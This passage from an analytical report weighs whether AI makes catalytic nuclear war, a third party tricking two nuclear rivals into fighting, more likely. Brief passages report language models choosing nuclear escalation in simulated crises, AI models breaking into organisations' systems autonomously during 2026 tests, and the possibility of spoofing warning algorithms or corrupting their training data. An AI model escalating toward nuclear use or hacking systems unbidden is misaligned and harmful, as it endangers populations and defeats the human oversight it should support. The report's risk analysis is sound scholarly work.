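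The sceptics have written very little about third parties, and no one appears to have published a sustained argument since 2018 that catalytic nuclear war in particular is a marginal risk. The sceptics ask whether AI and other new technologies make nuclear war more likely in general, so their answers need some adapting before they apply to a third party's attempt to provoke a war.

### Politics before technology

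Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) that states usually use a new weapon to pursue the aims they already had. He criticises studies of nuclear stability for rarely naming real countries. He says scholars instead imagine a generic nuclear state facing an identical rival and ask whether some technology would tempt it to strike first. Johnson's States B and C fit that description.

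Kroenig argues that the danger from new weapons depends mostly on which states have them. In his view, the United States and its allies are broadly content with the existing order and would use new weapons to defend it, while Russia and China want to revise it. As evidence from the Cold War, he counts 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents, 13 of which Moscow started. The count supports the claim that ambitions matter, but it can't show how much weapons mattered, because both sides were acquiring new ones throughout.

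Johnson's scenarios depend on B striking first because it fears losing its weapons to C. Kroenig also rejects this "use it or lose it" reasoning as a false dilemma, since a state in a crisis has many options besides suffering a disarming attack and launching one. B could disperse its launchers, for example, or call C's leaders. To strike first, B would have to deliberately choose the most dangerous option. Kroenig never mentions third-party provocation, but this objection applies to a deceived leader as much as to a well-informed one. It is weaker if the plotter has corrupted the warning system, because a leader who believes missiles are in the air has only minutes to act and fewer options.

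Kroenig's division of the world into satisfied and dissatisfied powers is less reassuring. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine Washington using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. But a third party trying to start a war only needs leaders in Moscow or Beijing to believe such an attack is possible, and the Soviet alert during Able Archer suggests that some of them might.

Kroenig does not conclude that the risk is small either. He fears that a technological edge, real or imagined, could tempt Russia or China to attack an American ally, and that the resulting war could turn nuclear. Because he thinks a technology can be dangerous without threatening anyone's nuclear forces, he considers the threat more widespread than other scholars do.

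Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, tested a similar idea against three Cold War cases. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, the cases covered nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the means of attacking an enemy's command systems. Talmadge found that technology was "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". Political and military leaders had usually decided what risks to run before the technology played a part, and it then sped up existing pressures.

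Her clearest example is MC 48, the strategy of massive nuclear retaliation that NATO adopted in 1954. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of the article, explains that NATO made this threat when it had only rudimentary means of carrying it out. As the weapons improved, policymakers became more cautious about escalation. If technology had been driving events, the threats should have grown with capability.

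MC 48 is good evidence about threats that governments make on purpose. A catalytic plot instead works by misleading a government, and Talmadge allows technology a larger role in such cases, particularly if it seems to give an advantage to whoever moves first. She also takes the risk of escalation seriously, arguing in an article on China that a conventional war with the United States could threaten China's nuclear forces enough for Beijing to see limited nuclear use as its least bad option, despite its no-first-use pledge. The South Asian Voices reviewer largely accepts her framework but doubts that Cold War lessons apply to India and Pakistan, which are neighbours of unequal strength.

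None of Talmadge's three cases tests a provocation by an outsider, and "rarely sufficient" is less reassuring for such a plot than it sounds. Suppose that politics produces a serious crisis between B and C one year in ten, and that a plotter then has one chance in 1,000 of turning it into nuclear war. The annual risk is:

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

If AI makes the plot ten times as likely to work, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000 a year, even though AI causes none of the crises. These invented figures illustrate how politics can be the main cause of nuclear crises while technology still greatly affects how they end.

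Talmadge's article appeared in a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Studies that she edited with two colleagues, and Grauer welcomes the collection as a correction to dire predictions. He also notes that its contributors mostly study one technology at a time, whereas states will use several together. A plotter would also combine technologies, and might pair a forged video with a hacked sensor. *Products of patrons and producers* criticises the wider field for treating new technologies as finished objects with predetermined strategic effects, a criticism that applies to confident optimism as well as confident alarm.

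### Leaders who keep the decision for themselves

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on technology and war, makes a narrower argument in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers in June 2026. He thinks that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear use, and that no leader would blindly follow its advice. The essay responds partly to a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulated crises. Singer does not dispute this figure, but argues that no one would put a language model in that position.

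Some of his reasons are technical and much the same as Geist and Lohn's: the lack of data from real nuclear wars, and the ease of deceiving AI. His main reason is political. Leaders regard the decision to use nuclear weapons as the most important of their lives, and most trust their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed delegating it would face a public outcry, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power.

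Singer adds that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about ordinary procurement, but a secret nuclear project would probably not appear in published requests.

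The rule that leaders refuse to delegate has at least one exception, the Soviet system known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). It was apparently meant to launch the remaining Soviet missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. Ford believes Russia still has it in service. He agrees with Singer that more such systems are unlikely, though he does not rule out North Korea building one. Perimeter would be hard for a plotter to exploit, because the plotter would have to fake nuclear explosions and cut off the General Staff at the same time.

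Ford and Singer disagree about using AI to advise leaders. Ford thinks it highly likely that leaders will increasingly use AI to support nuclear decisions, and he can see advantages. An American president under attack would have a few minutes to choose from a short menu of prepared options. Software might help work out alternatives, such as a strike that spared certain targets, and estimate how many civilians each would kill. Ford compares this with the present system, not with an ideal one that allows hours for deliberation and a room full of experts.

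Singer's argument also focuses on the leader, who may depend on AI without ever consulting it. As Dumbacher pointed out, other people sort the evidence before it reaches a president, and they may use software to do it. Ford recounts reports that Israeli officers under pressure in Gaza sometimes approved target lists from an AI program called Lavender as a formality. He says he cannot judge from outside whether the reports are fair, and choosing targets in Gaza is very different from assessing a nuclear warning. But the analyst who wrote the false report about the Chinese ship was not a national leader either, and that report still started an operation.

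In the second half of his essay, Singer argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war by fuelling an arms race, adding to misperception, and enabling weapons that leave less time to decide. He estimates that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut the decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. He writes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

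Singer also gives a good answer to Kroenig. In the 1950s Americans believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them, first in bombers and then in missiles. Neither gap existed, but Singer thinks the belief in them contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, leaders' beliefs about technology are part of politics, so it is hard to say whether technology or politics matters more.

Singer does not discuss a third party that sets two states against each other. His case against delegation rules out only plots that need a machine with the authority to launch. The main catalytic scenarios don't need one, and in Johnson's scenarios a person always gives the launch order.

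### What the pledges of human control cover

Several governments have promised to keep that person. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford calls the statement "low-hanging fruit". Singer thinks it was easy to make because neither man would ever have considered the alternative.

France, Britain and the United States had made an earlier pledge in a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices, which they submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. In September 2024 the same three countries and Pakistan were among those that endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI, which included maintaining human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues note that states have not agreed on what human control means. It could mean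 that a person makes each decision, or only that a person supervises the machine and can step in. States have also not specified which of the many actions leading up to a launch a human must perform.

American law contains a similar commitment in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its heading as "Sense of Congress", and such statements normally express a view without binding anyone. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section as saying that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The campaign group Encode, which helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in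 FY2025 NDAA* that it leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications.

A later Senate bill, S.4113, would be firmer, prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The same section urges the department to adopt AI aggressively elsewhere.

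All these measures apply to the order to fire and barely cover the information behind it. Suppose hackers working for state A put a false missile track on American screens. Officers assess the alarm using software that rates it as credible, and they brief the president. The president decides to retaliate and confirms their identity, and the crews authenticate the order and carry it out. Because humans made every decision, the launch would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, the human-action principle in section 1638 and the ban in the Senate bill.

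Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, similarly calls official assurances that a human remains "in the loop" true but misleading, because the nuclear powers use AI to detect threats and select targets. One of the two people who wrote RAND's 2018 study also told the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI could make war more likely even with humans nominally in control, by making leaders fear that they would lose if they hesitated.

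The pledges have some value against a plotter. If a machine could launch on its own, a plotter would only need to deceive its sensors, whereas a person may notice that the apparent attack makes no sense. Petrov distrusted the alarm in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, and he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with so few. But his colleagues also found nothing on radar or through telescopes, and the pledges do not guarantee that another officer would have a second source or the time to consult it.

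### Cyberattacks that did not escalate

States have been attacking each other's computers for decades, often while denying it, and these attacks have rarely led to anything worse. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because a serious attack takes a long time to prepare, its effects are often limited, and its secrecy lets the victim respond quietly or not at all.

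Valeriano and Jensen, in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, go further and describe cyber operations as "off-ramps" from war. They observe that the cyber war that pundits had long predicted had not arrived. In conflicts such as those in Ukraine and against the Islamic State, hackers had mostly collected intelligence. One off-ramp came in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes, and American officials told reporters that the United States had carried out a cyberattack instead. The attack let the United States respond without killing anyone.

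The pattern has held since then, although militaries have used cyberattacks more openly. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026. Russia used them when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The introduction concludes that cyberattacks and other new weapons have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. The collection's contributors are nevertheless pessimistic about the next few years, because new technologies shorten the time for decisions and create new chances for misperception.

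This research mainly concerns rivals attacking each other, but it is also relevant to Johnson's simplest scenario, in which an outsider hacks B and C and each blames the other. A victim reacts to what it believes, so if states usually hold back after blaming a rival for a cyberattack, they should usually hold back even when the blame is mistaken. Nothing in the record resembles the first strike that B launches in Johnson's scenario.

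How much comfort to take from a clean record depends on its length and on what it contains. If none of n similar and independent operations led to nuclear escalation, a common statistical rule gives an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, for the chance that the next one will:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

For an illustrative 300 operations, the limit is about 1 per cent. That is loose for an event as bad as nuclear war, although the true chance may be far lower.

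The rule also depends on the next operation being like the earlier ones. Most states that hack a rival want information or a limited effect, and they avoid targets that might start a war. A catalytic plotter would want a war, and so would seek out those targets, such as an early-warning system, and act when the rivals were already close to fighting.

Governments have prepared for attacks of that kind even though none is known to have led to war. Ford describes a unit that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff set up in 1982–83 to explore, among other things, how to jam Soviet military networks and inject false signals into them. The plan was to use these methods against Moscow's nuclear command in a full-scale war. Ford assumes that such attacks are still possible and that AI could make them more practical. He also worries that a state that wrongly concluded that its NC3 was under attack might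 feel it had to fire while it still could.

These plans were for a superpower in wartime, so an outsider might not be able to do the same in peacetime. But the plans show that the most dangerous cyber operations are largely missing from the sceptics' evidence. Most of that evidence also predates AI models that could break into real organisations' systems by themselves, as several did during tests in 2026.

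### Doubts about a disarming strike

A false warning is most dangerous to a state that expects to lose its weapons, so the risk of a catalytic war depends partly on whether AI can threaten a secure second strike. Horowitz and colleagues accept that machine learning could, in principle, help find hidden launchers and submarines. Their reservation is about time, which is also the main obstacle in RAND's model of a single launcher. A disarming strike has to overcome that obstacle for nearly every target at once.

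The difficulty grows quickly with the number of targets. If an attacker has probability q of finding and destroying each launcher, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all n of them is:

qⁿ

If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of ten, but less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 100. On average, five of the 100 would survive. Shared weaknesses, such as a single command link, would make the attacker's task easier, and decoys would make it harder.

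Ford points out that even finding the launchers is hard. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had great trouble locating Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. He is also unsure who would gain if AI made submarines easy to find. The United States would lose the concealment its submarines rely on, but Russia and China keep theirs in small, defended areas near home, which an enemy might be able to search sooner than the open ocean.

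These doubts bear on an outsider's plot in a way that none of the authors spells out. Suppose B suspects that C is about to attack. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the damage B would suffer if it waited and the attack came, and S the damage that C's surviving weapons would do if B struck first. If B waits and no attack comes, B suffers no damage. Striking first then lowers B's expected damage only if:

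p > S / D

If a first strike would reduce the damage by only a tenth, B would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that C was about to attack. If it would halve the damage, 50 per cent would be enough. A forger therefore has a much harder job when neither side can disarm the other, however good the forgery is. This reasoning applies to leaders who weigh the expected damage before pre-empting, but does not cover launch on warning, where the aim is to retaliate before the missiles are destroyed.

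The main reply is that leaders act on what they fear. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) disagrees with the sceptics and warns that emerging technologies could profoundly affect retaliatory forces. Some planners already take such threats seriously. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that recommends mobile land-based missiles for the United States, because AI and better sensors might expose its submarines. They also quote Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, as saying that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. American officials believe China may be moving towards launch on warning. AI is probably only one of several reasons for that shift, and Su and colleagues find no direct link between AI and the warning systems that the posture requires.

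Kroenig disputes the premise that an unequal balance of power is dangerous. He cites research that associates unequal power with peace, since equally matched states find it harder to agree on who would win a war. Obvious nuclear superiority might therefore be more stable than parity. However, the weaker state may not accept its position, and might turn to the risky automation that Horowitz expects more confident states to avoid.

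New technology could also strengthen the weaker side. Nelson (2025) argues in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* that some applications may improve defences and make rivals feel less threatened by each other, particularly if states combine them with arms control that limits the qualities of weapons as well as their numbers.

Horowitz and colleagues, who proposed the hijacked-weapon scenario, are the only sceptics here who discuss a third party directly, and they do not dismiss the danger.

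### Provocations that leaders let pass

The closest thing to a direct argument against catalytic risk is an October 2024 commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2024) argues that crossing a red line does not make war inevitable, because leaders choose how to respond and often try to lower tensions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington held off retaliating after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers but did not start a war between the United States and Iran.

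The drone strike partly resembles a catalytic plot, since a group outside both governments killed American soldiers and Iran was a natural suspect. But Iran backed the group, so suspicion of Tehran was justified, and Iran has no nuclear weapons. The United States and Iran did go to war two years later. The case shows that leaders can face a deadly provocation without going to war over it, a possibility Johnson's scenarios leave out, but it doesn't show that they always will.

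A more direct case would probably combine this record of restraint with better attribution, which would make it harder for a plotter to escape blame. It could also apply Kroenig's principle that aims matter more than tools to the plotter. Cheaper forgeries do not by themselves make anyone want B and C to destroy each other, and Johnson's article largely leaves motive aside. But an outsider may want much less than a nuclear war. A state that hoped only to draw two rivals into a border clash, or to break up their peace talks, would have an ordinary political motive, and it might misjudge how far the clash would escalate.

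## The steps from provocation to nuclear use, and which ones AI changes

Johnson mostly argues that AI makes it easier to deceive a nuclear-armed state, while the sceptics mostly argue that a deceived state would still hold back. Both could be right, because they are often arguing about different stages of a catalytic plot. To see how much each claim matters, it helps to divide the plot into steps and ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded.

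### A chain of probabilities

Suppose again that state A wants B and C to fight, and aims its deception at C. Once A makes an attempt, five more things have to happen. The probabilities here are invented, because nobody has measured any of them:

- The false signal or staged attack gets through to C (0.5).
- C believes it (0.2).
- C blames B (0.3).
- C answers with force (0.1).
- The exchange turns nuclear before the truth comes out (0.02).

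Each figure is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. The expected number of catalytic nuclear wars is then:

wars per year = attempts per year × P(gets through) × P(believes) × P(blames B) × P(uses force) × P(turns nuclear)

With these figures, the chance that an attempt leads to nuclear use is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000. If AI leads to ten times as many attempts and nothing else changes, the expected number that lead to nuclear use rises tenfold. A crisis can raise the risk more. If B and C are already close to war, the chance that C uses force might be 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the chance that the exchange turns nuclear 0.1 instead of 0.02. The chance per attempt is then 90 in 100,000, fifteen times as high.

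Doubling any one probability doubles the overall risk, but some have more room to rise than others. In this example, a hacker who always got through would only double the risk, and a forger whom C always believed would raise it fivefold. Together they would raise it tenfold, and AI could then do no more at those two steps. The chance that the exchange turns nuclear could in principle rise fiftyfold. These limits depend on the plot. Breaking into a missile-warning system may succeed far less than half the time, so AI could make a much bigger difference at the hacking step.

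Earlier attempts to model nuclear war this way either gave no probabilities or left out the plotter. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios and collects 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate the probabilities because that would take too much guesswork. They note that experts disagree even about how close the incidents came. Lewis and colleagues argue that many came quite close, while Tertrais argues that none has since the Second World War.

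Their model allows for a terrorist's nuclear explosion that sets off a war between states. But their summary diagram lists technical glitches, human error, military exercises and non-military events as the causes of false alarms, and omits alarms that someone plants on purpose.

### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct as long as they all describe the same situation. Multiplying averages estimated from each step's record gives the wrong result, because the same conditions can make several steps more likely at once.

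Suppose that one attempt in ten happens during a crisis. The average chance of force is then 0.12, and the average chance of nuclear use is 0.028. Using these separate averages gives a risk of about 10 in 100,000 per attempt. The true average is about 14 in 100,000, because both chances are higher during a crisis. Attempts during a crisis account for more than 60 per cent of the risk.

Baum and colleagues describe a state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons and a threshold that the inclination has to cross. In calm times the two are far apart, so a provocation that raises the inclination a little does not lead to nuclear use, but in a crisis the same provocation may be enough.

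A plotter can also choose when to act. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled American and Russian false alarms as Poisson processes, in which events happen at random at some average rate. That is reasonable for a faulty sensor, whose errors don't depend on whether there is a crisis. But a plotter can wait for a crisis, so nearly every attempt would carry the higher risk that a false alarm poses during one.

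Other links between the steps reduce the risk. If A's first few forgeries fail and become public, C's analysts will trust the next one less, so ten times as many attempts may produce much less than ten times the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about a formula common in national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Attackers adapt to defences, so the three factors do not vary independently, and AI may affect all of them at once. The report recommends using the formula as a rough guide, not a literal equation.

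The probabilities of these steps also depend on the type of plot. If C believes a forged video of B's generals planning an attack, it already blames B. After a hijacked drone destroys a radar, C knows that the attack happened but may wonder who ordered it.

### Where each author expects AI to matter

Johnson expects AI to matter mostly in the early steps, from how often someone attempts a provocation to whether the target blames its rival. Lin and Dumbacher also think AI mainly affects what officials believe.

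Geist and Lohn expect AI to affect the first and last steps, since subversion could help a false signal get through and tracking missile launchers could make nuclear use more likely. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green emphasise the hijacking and the speed of the fighting that follows.

Talmadge and Singer think technology mainly affects the late steps, where it can speed up escalation or leave leaders less time to decide. Kroenig and RAND's Complacents come closest to thinking that AI has little effect on any of the steps. The record of cyberattacks suggests that the step to the use of force was unlikely before AI improved.

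Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks AI's effect on whether C believes a false warning will change as militaries gain experience with the technology. At first they may trust a new system too much and stop looking for its mistakes. Horowitz notes that third parties might be able to spoof a warning algorithm, and that a military that fully trusted one might remove the officers who could catch the error. Later the system may become better than its users think, and they might ignore it when it correctly identifies a forgery. Horowitz thinks the evidence is still too thin for an empirical assessment.

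Austin Long, a former strategic stability official on the American Joint Staff, is more optimistic in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). AI could compare sensor readings with records of past missile launches and with intelligence about how ready the other side's forces are. Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of today's partly automated system. But he is considering ordinary false alarms, and a plotter would try to make the launch data and the intelligence agree. Other participants in the discussion worried about losing the delay that gives diplomats time to talk. That delay also gives governments time to discover a catalytic plot.

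### The record for each mechanism

The table sorts mechanisms into three groups: those that have occurred in a nuclear crisis, those that have occurred only in other settings, and those that authors assume. A false alarm of nuclear attack counts as a nuclear crisis.

| Step | Mechanism | Status | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | An outsider tries to start a nuclear war between two rivals | Only assumed | No public case |
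| Gets through | False attack data reach a warning centre by mistake | Observed in a nuclear crisis | Exercise data at NORAD in 1979; Petrov's alarm in 1983 |
| Gets through | An outsider plants false data in a warning system | Only assumed | No public case |
| Gets through | An outside state's AI-enabled drones hit a nuclear power's warning radar | Observed elsewhere | Ukraine's strikes on Russia, in its own war |
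| Gets through | An outsider takes over an autonomous weapon and chooses its target | Only assumed | Interference has sent drones off course, but not to a chosen strategic target |
| Believes | Officials take a false report of an attack seriously | Observed in a nuclear crisis | The Cuban missile crisis in 1962 |
| Believes | An AI-made falsehood reaches military planners | Observed elsewhere | The report about the Chinese ship in 2026, which nobody planted |
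| Believes | A forged video convinces leaders that a nuclear rival is about to attack | Only assumed | No public case |
| Blames the rival | A state blames its nuclear rival for a militant attack | Observed in a nuclear crisis | India in April 2025; Pakistan denied involvement |
| Blames the rival | A forgery makes a state blame the wrong nuclear rival | Only assumed | No public case |
| Uses force | A state strikes its nuclear rival after a provocation | Observed in a nuclear crisis | India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 |
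| Turns nuclear | Nuclear forces go on alert over a misread event | Observed in a nuclear crisis | Soviet aircraft during Able Archer in 1983 |
| Turns nuclear | AI chooses nuclear escalation | Observed elsewhere | Language models in simulated crises |
| Turns nuclear | A deceived leader orders a nuclear strike | Only assumed | No case |

None of the mechanisms observed in a nuclear crisis depended on AI, and the AI mechanisms in the table have occurred only outside nuclear crises or not at all. The evidence that a nuclear-armed state may strike its rival after a provocation is therefore good, but there is much less evidence that AI makes such a strike more likely.

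The cases also come from separate episodes, whereas a plot needs every step to succeed in the same episode. The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan comes closest, since a militant attack led India to blame Pakistan and use force. But nobody had to forge the attack, and the fighting ended without nuclear use.

### SIPRI's question about new and existing risks

Chernavskikh and Palayer (SIPRI, 2025) ask whether AI creates new risks of nuclear escalation, worsens existing ones, or fundamentally changes how escalation works. A new risk would be a route to war that did not exist before. Worsening an existing risk would make one of the steps in the chain more likely. Changing how escalation works would change the steps themselves, for example by letting software on both sides respond before any leader had decided to.

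The paper leaves the question open and calls for research on specific scenarios. It concentrates on two military uses of AI, leaving aside AI inside nuclear command and on nuclear delivery vehicles.

An AI decision-support system can push an official towards escalation through its layout or choice of words, even if it only describes events. Systems that predict events are good at "puzzles", such as where a missile will land, but bad at "mysteries", such as what a rival intends. This weakness would help a plotter, because most catalytic plots depend on one country misjudging another's intentions.

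The other use is autonomy in conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces. This could make the step to nuclear use more likely, because a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons may fire them early. The state with the better conventional weapons might also be more willing to attack its rival's nuclear forces. Political decisions can make this step more likely as well. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on air attacks as a possible reason for nuclear use, and it explicitly includes drones. A drone attack staged by an outsider could therefore fall into a category that Russia has already linked to nuclear use, although Russian leaders would still have to decide how to respond.

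Most of the examples fit the second possibility, that AI makes existing risks worse. Automation bias and entanglement, for instance, are older than modern AI. Tampering with an AI system's training data is closer to a new risk, since older software had no such data to corrupt. The best argument that AI alters escalation is the paper's claim that AI can change who makes critical decisions, and where and how they make them. Humans may keep formal control but lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement. The paper does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

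The same technology could have different effects in different places. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have reason to fear fallout from their own weapons, but they also have less warning of an attack. The number of people who must agree to a launch matters too, and SIPRI suggests requiring human authorisation at several points. SIPRI's researchers think a collective body may have to approve a launch in China, but Singer writes in an essay for AI Frontiers that the chairman of the Central Military Commission holds sole authority. If Singer is right, a plotter might have to convince only one person.

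### How smaller wars draw in great powers

A third party may want only a limited war and still cause a larger one. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts might lead to war between great powers. They argue that researchers have neglected these conflicts and test the assumption that such conflicts pose much less catastrophic risk than direct rivalry between great powers.

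Their main model, published in August 2026, follows a single war as it escalates:

P(great-power war | smaller war) = rate of smaller wars × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The involvement rate is the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the escalation rate is the chance that this leads towards a direct confrontation, and the last term is the chance that efforts to contain it fail.

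The formula contains a mistake. The left side is the probability of a great-power war given that a smaller war has already happened, so the frequency of smaller wars should not affect it. Multiplying by that frequency gives the expected number of great-power wars in a period. If two smaller wars a year each had a 0.3 per cent chance of becoming a great-power war (invented figures), the formula would give the yearly total of 0.6 per cent instead of the 0.3 per cent chance for each war. The mistake does not affect the paper's conclusions, because the authors never put numbers into the formula.

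A second model covers slower effects, such as lost trust and arms races:

P(great-power war | smaller wars) = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes war

An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference, and anything above 1 means they add to the danger.

Kempkey and colleagues then judge how each factor will change as AI improves. They think great-power involvement and escalation are "likely" to increase, and the ability to de-escalate is "somewhat likely" to get worse. They consider the instability effect likely to grow as disinformation spreads and states change patrons, and somewhat likely to grow as wars become testing grounds for military AI. Most of their near-term judgements are one step weaker. Overall, they think it somewhat likely that proxy wars will make great-power war more probable.

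The paper's caveats limit what its judgements can show. The judgements give a level of confidence that a factor will rise, but not the size of the rise. A 70 per cent chance that a probability will increase is compatible with an increase from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent. They also all depend on smaller states and armed groups getting access to capable AI. Several of the paper's pathways involve the spread of AI, so treating them separately may count that trend twice. Other pathways may reinforce each other, which would make the separate estimates too low. The paper doesn't calculate which effect is larger.

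The Cold War is the most serious difficulty for their argument, because its dozens of proxy wars produced no direct war between the superpowers. They reply that the pressure to escalate was high but that leaders contained it, helped by reliable communication, hours to decide, and some distance between patrons and proxies. They fear that AI will weaken all three. As evidence of the pressure, they cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early warning between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. They also cite Malmstrom Air Force Base, where American crews rushed Minuteman missiles onto alert with so few safeguards that a single crew could physically have launched them.

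The false alarms can also support the opposite conclusion, since staff dismissed them all. There were 1,152 alarms without a nuclear war, so the rule of thumb used earlier for cyberattacks gives an upper limit of about 0.26 per cent on the chance that the next alarm leads to one. The invented figures at the start of this section imply a chance of about 0.012 per cent for a signal that has already got through. The record is therefore consistent with those figures, with a risk twenty times as high, and with a risk close to zero. It also provides little evidence about a convincing alarm that someone plants during a crisis.

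The paper's factors are also linked to each other. From 2014, Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine to pursue its aims while denying involvement, and the sharper confrontation with NATO came after it invaded openly in 2022. A state that becomes more deeply involved might therefore also try harder to avoid escalation, at least while it can still deny its involvement.

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a simpler formula that multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the severity. They think fighters who gain skills in war zones will become more likely to succeed but probably won't attempt more attacks, because training does not change what they want. They expect AI help with planning to increase both the number of attempts and the chance of success. The same distinction between means and motive applies to catalytic plots.

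The paper comes closest to describing a catalytic plot when it warns that synthetic media could "manufacture provocations" between states. Its evidence on disinformation mostly concerns people within one country, and it presents the extension to great powers as a hypothesis. In its main model, a small state could drag in its patron by getting into a fight, even if nobody wanted a great-power war or deceived anyone. This resembles the older meaning of "catalytic" that the French used to justify their nuclear force. Exposing a forgery would not stop such a war, because the patron would already know who was fighting and would have joined anyway.

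## Whether a false signal would be exposed in time

A catalytic plot depends on a mistake, so it fails if the target corrects the mistake before acting on it. To do that, the target's staff must find out that a signal is false, or that someone other than the rival is behind it, before their leaders have to decide how to respond.

### How long a leader has

A false warning of a missile attack would leave the least time to expose it. American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch sequence. That left 25 minutes for detecting the missiles, assessing the data, briefing the president and deciding whether to launch, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

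Officials objected to this schedule long before the current debate about AI. In a critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), Carter administration officials accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but thought that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

A forged video or a hacked network doesn't start such a countdown, so leaders can take much longer to respond. After the militant attack of April 2025, India waited about two weeks before it struck Pakistan.

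### What a forged missile attack would have to get past

The United States checks its infrared satellites against its radars, a practice called dual phenomenology. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the procedures, using a 2011 instruction from the command in charge of American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced that instruction, but few public documents are as detailed.

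Warning crews first detect an event against background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. They then work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and notify the command centres. The instruction concedes that false reports can be reduced but never eliminated.

Suppose hackers working for A want C to see missiles coming from B, and C checks its warnings as the United States does. The hackers need to create a false heat signal in C's satellite data and, some minutes later, false radar tracks that match it in number, direction and speed. C's officers can also speak to the sensor crews, so the crews' own screens have to show the attack. Intelligence staff may wonder why B has done nothing to prepare for retaliation, and C's leader may telephone B.

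If the hackers have one chance in ten of deceiving each kind of sensor, and the two attempts are independent, they have one chance in 100 of deceiving both. But if both streams of data pass through one computer and the hackers can falsify its output, their chance could return to one in ten. The exercise data that alarmed NORAD in 1979 entered the system at such a shared point, downstream of the sensors.

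Calling B is a weak check when missiles seem to be in the air, because B would deny an attack even if it had launched one. The person on the line may also be an impostor, as a hoax call to Pakistan's president showed in 2008. In a slower crisis, the two sides can exchange evidence as well as denials, which makes a double-sided attack harder to sustain.

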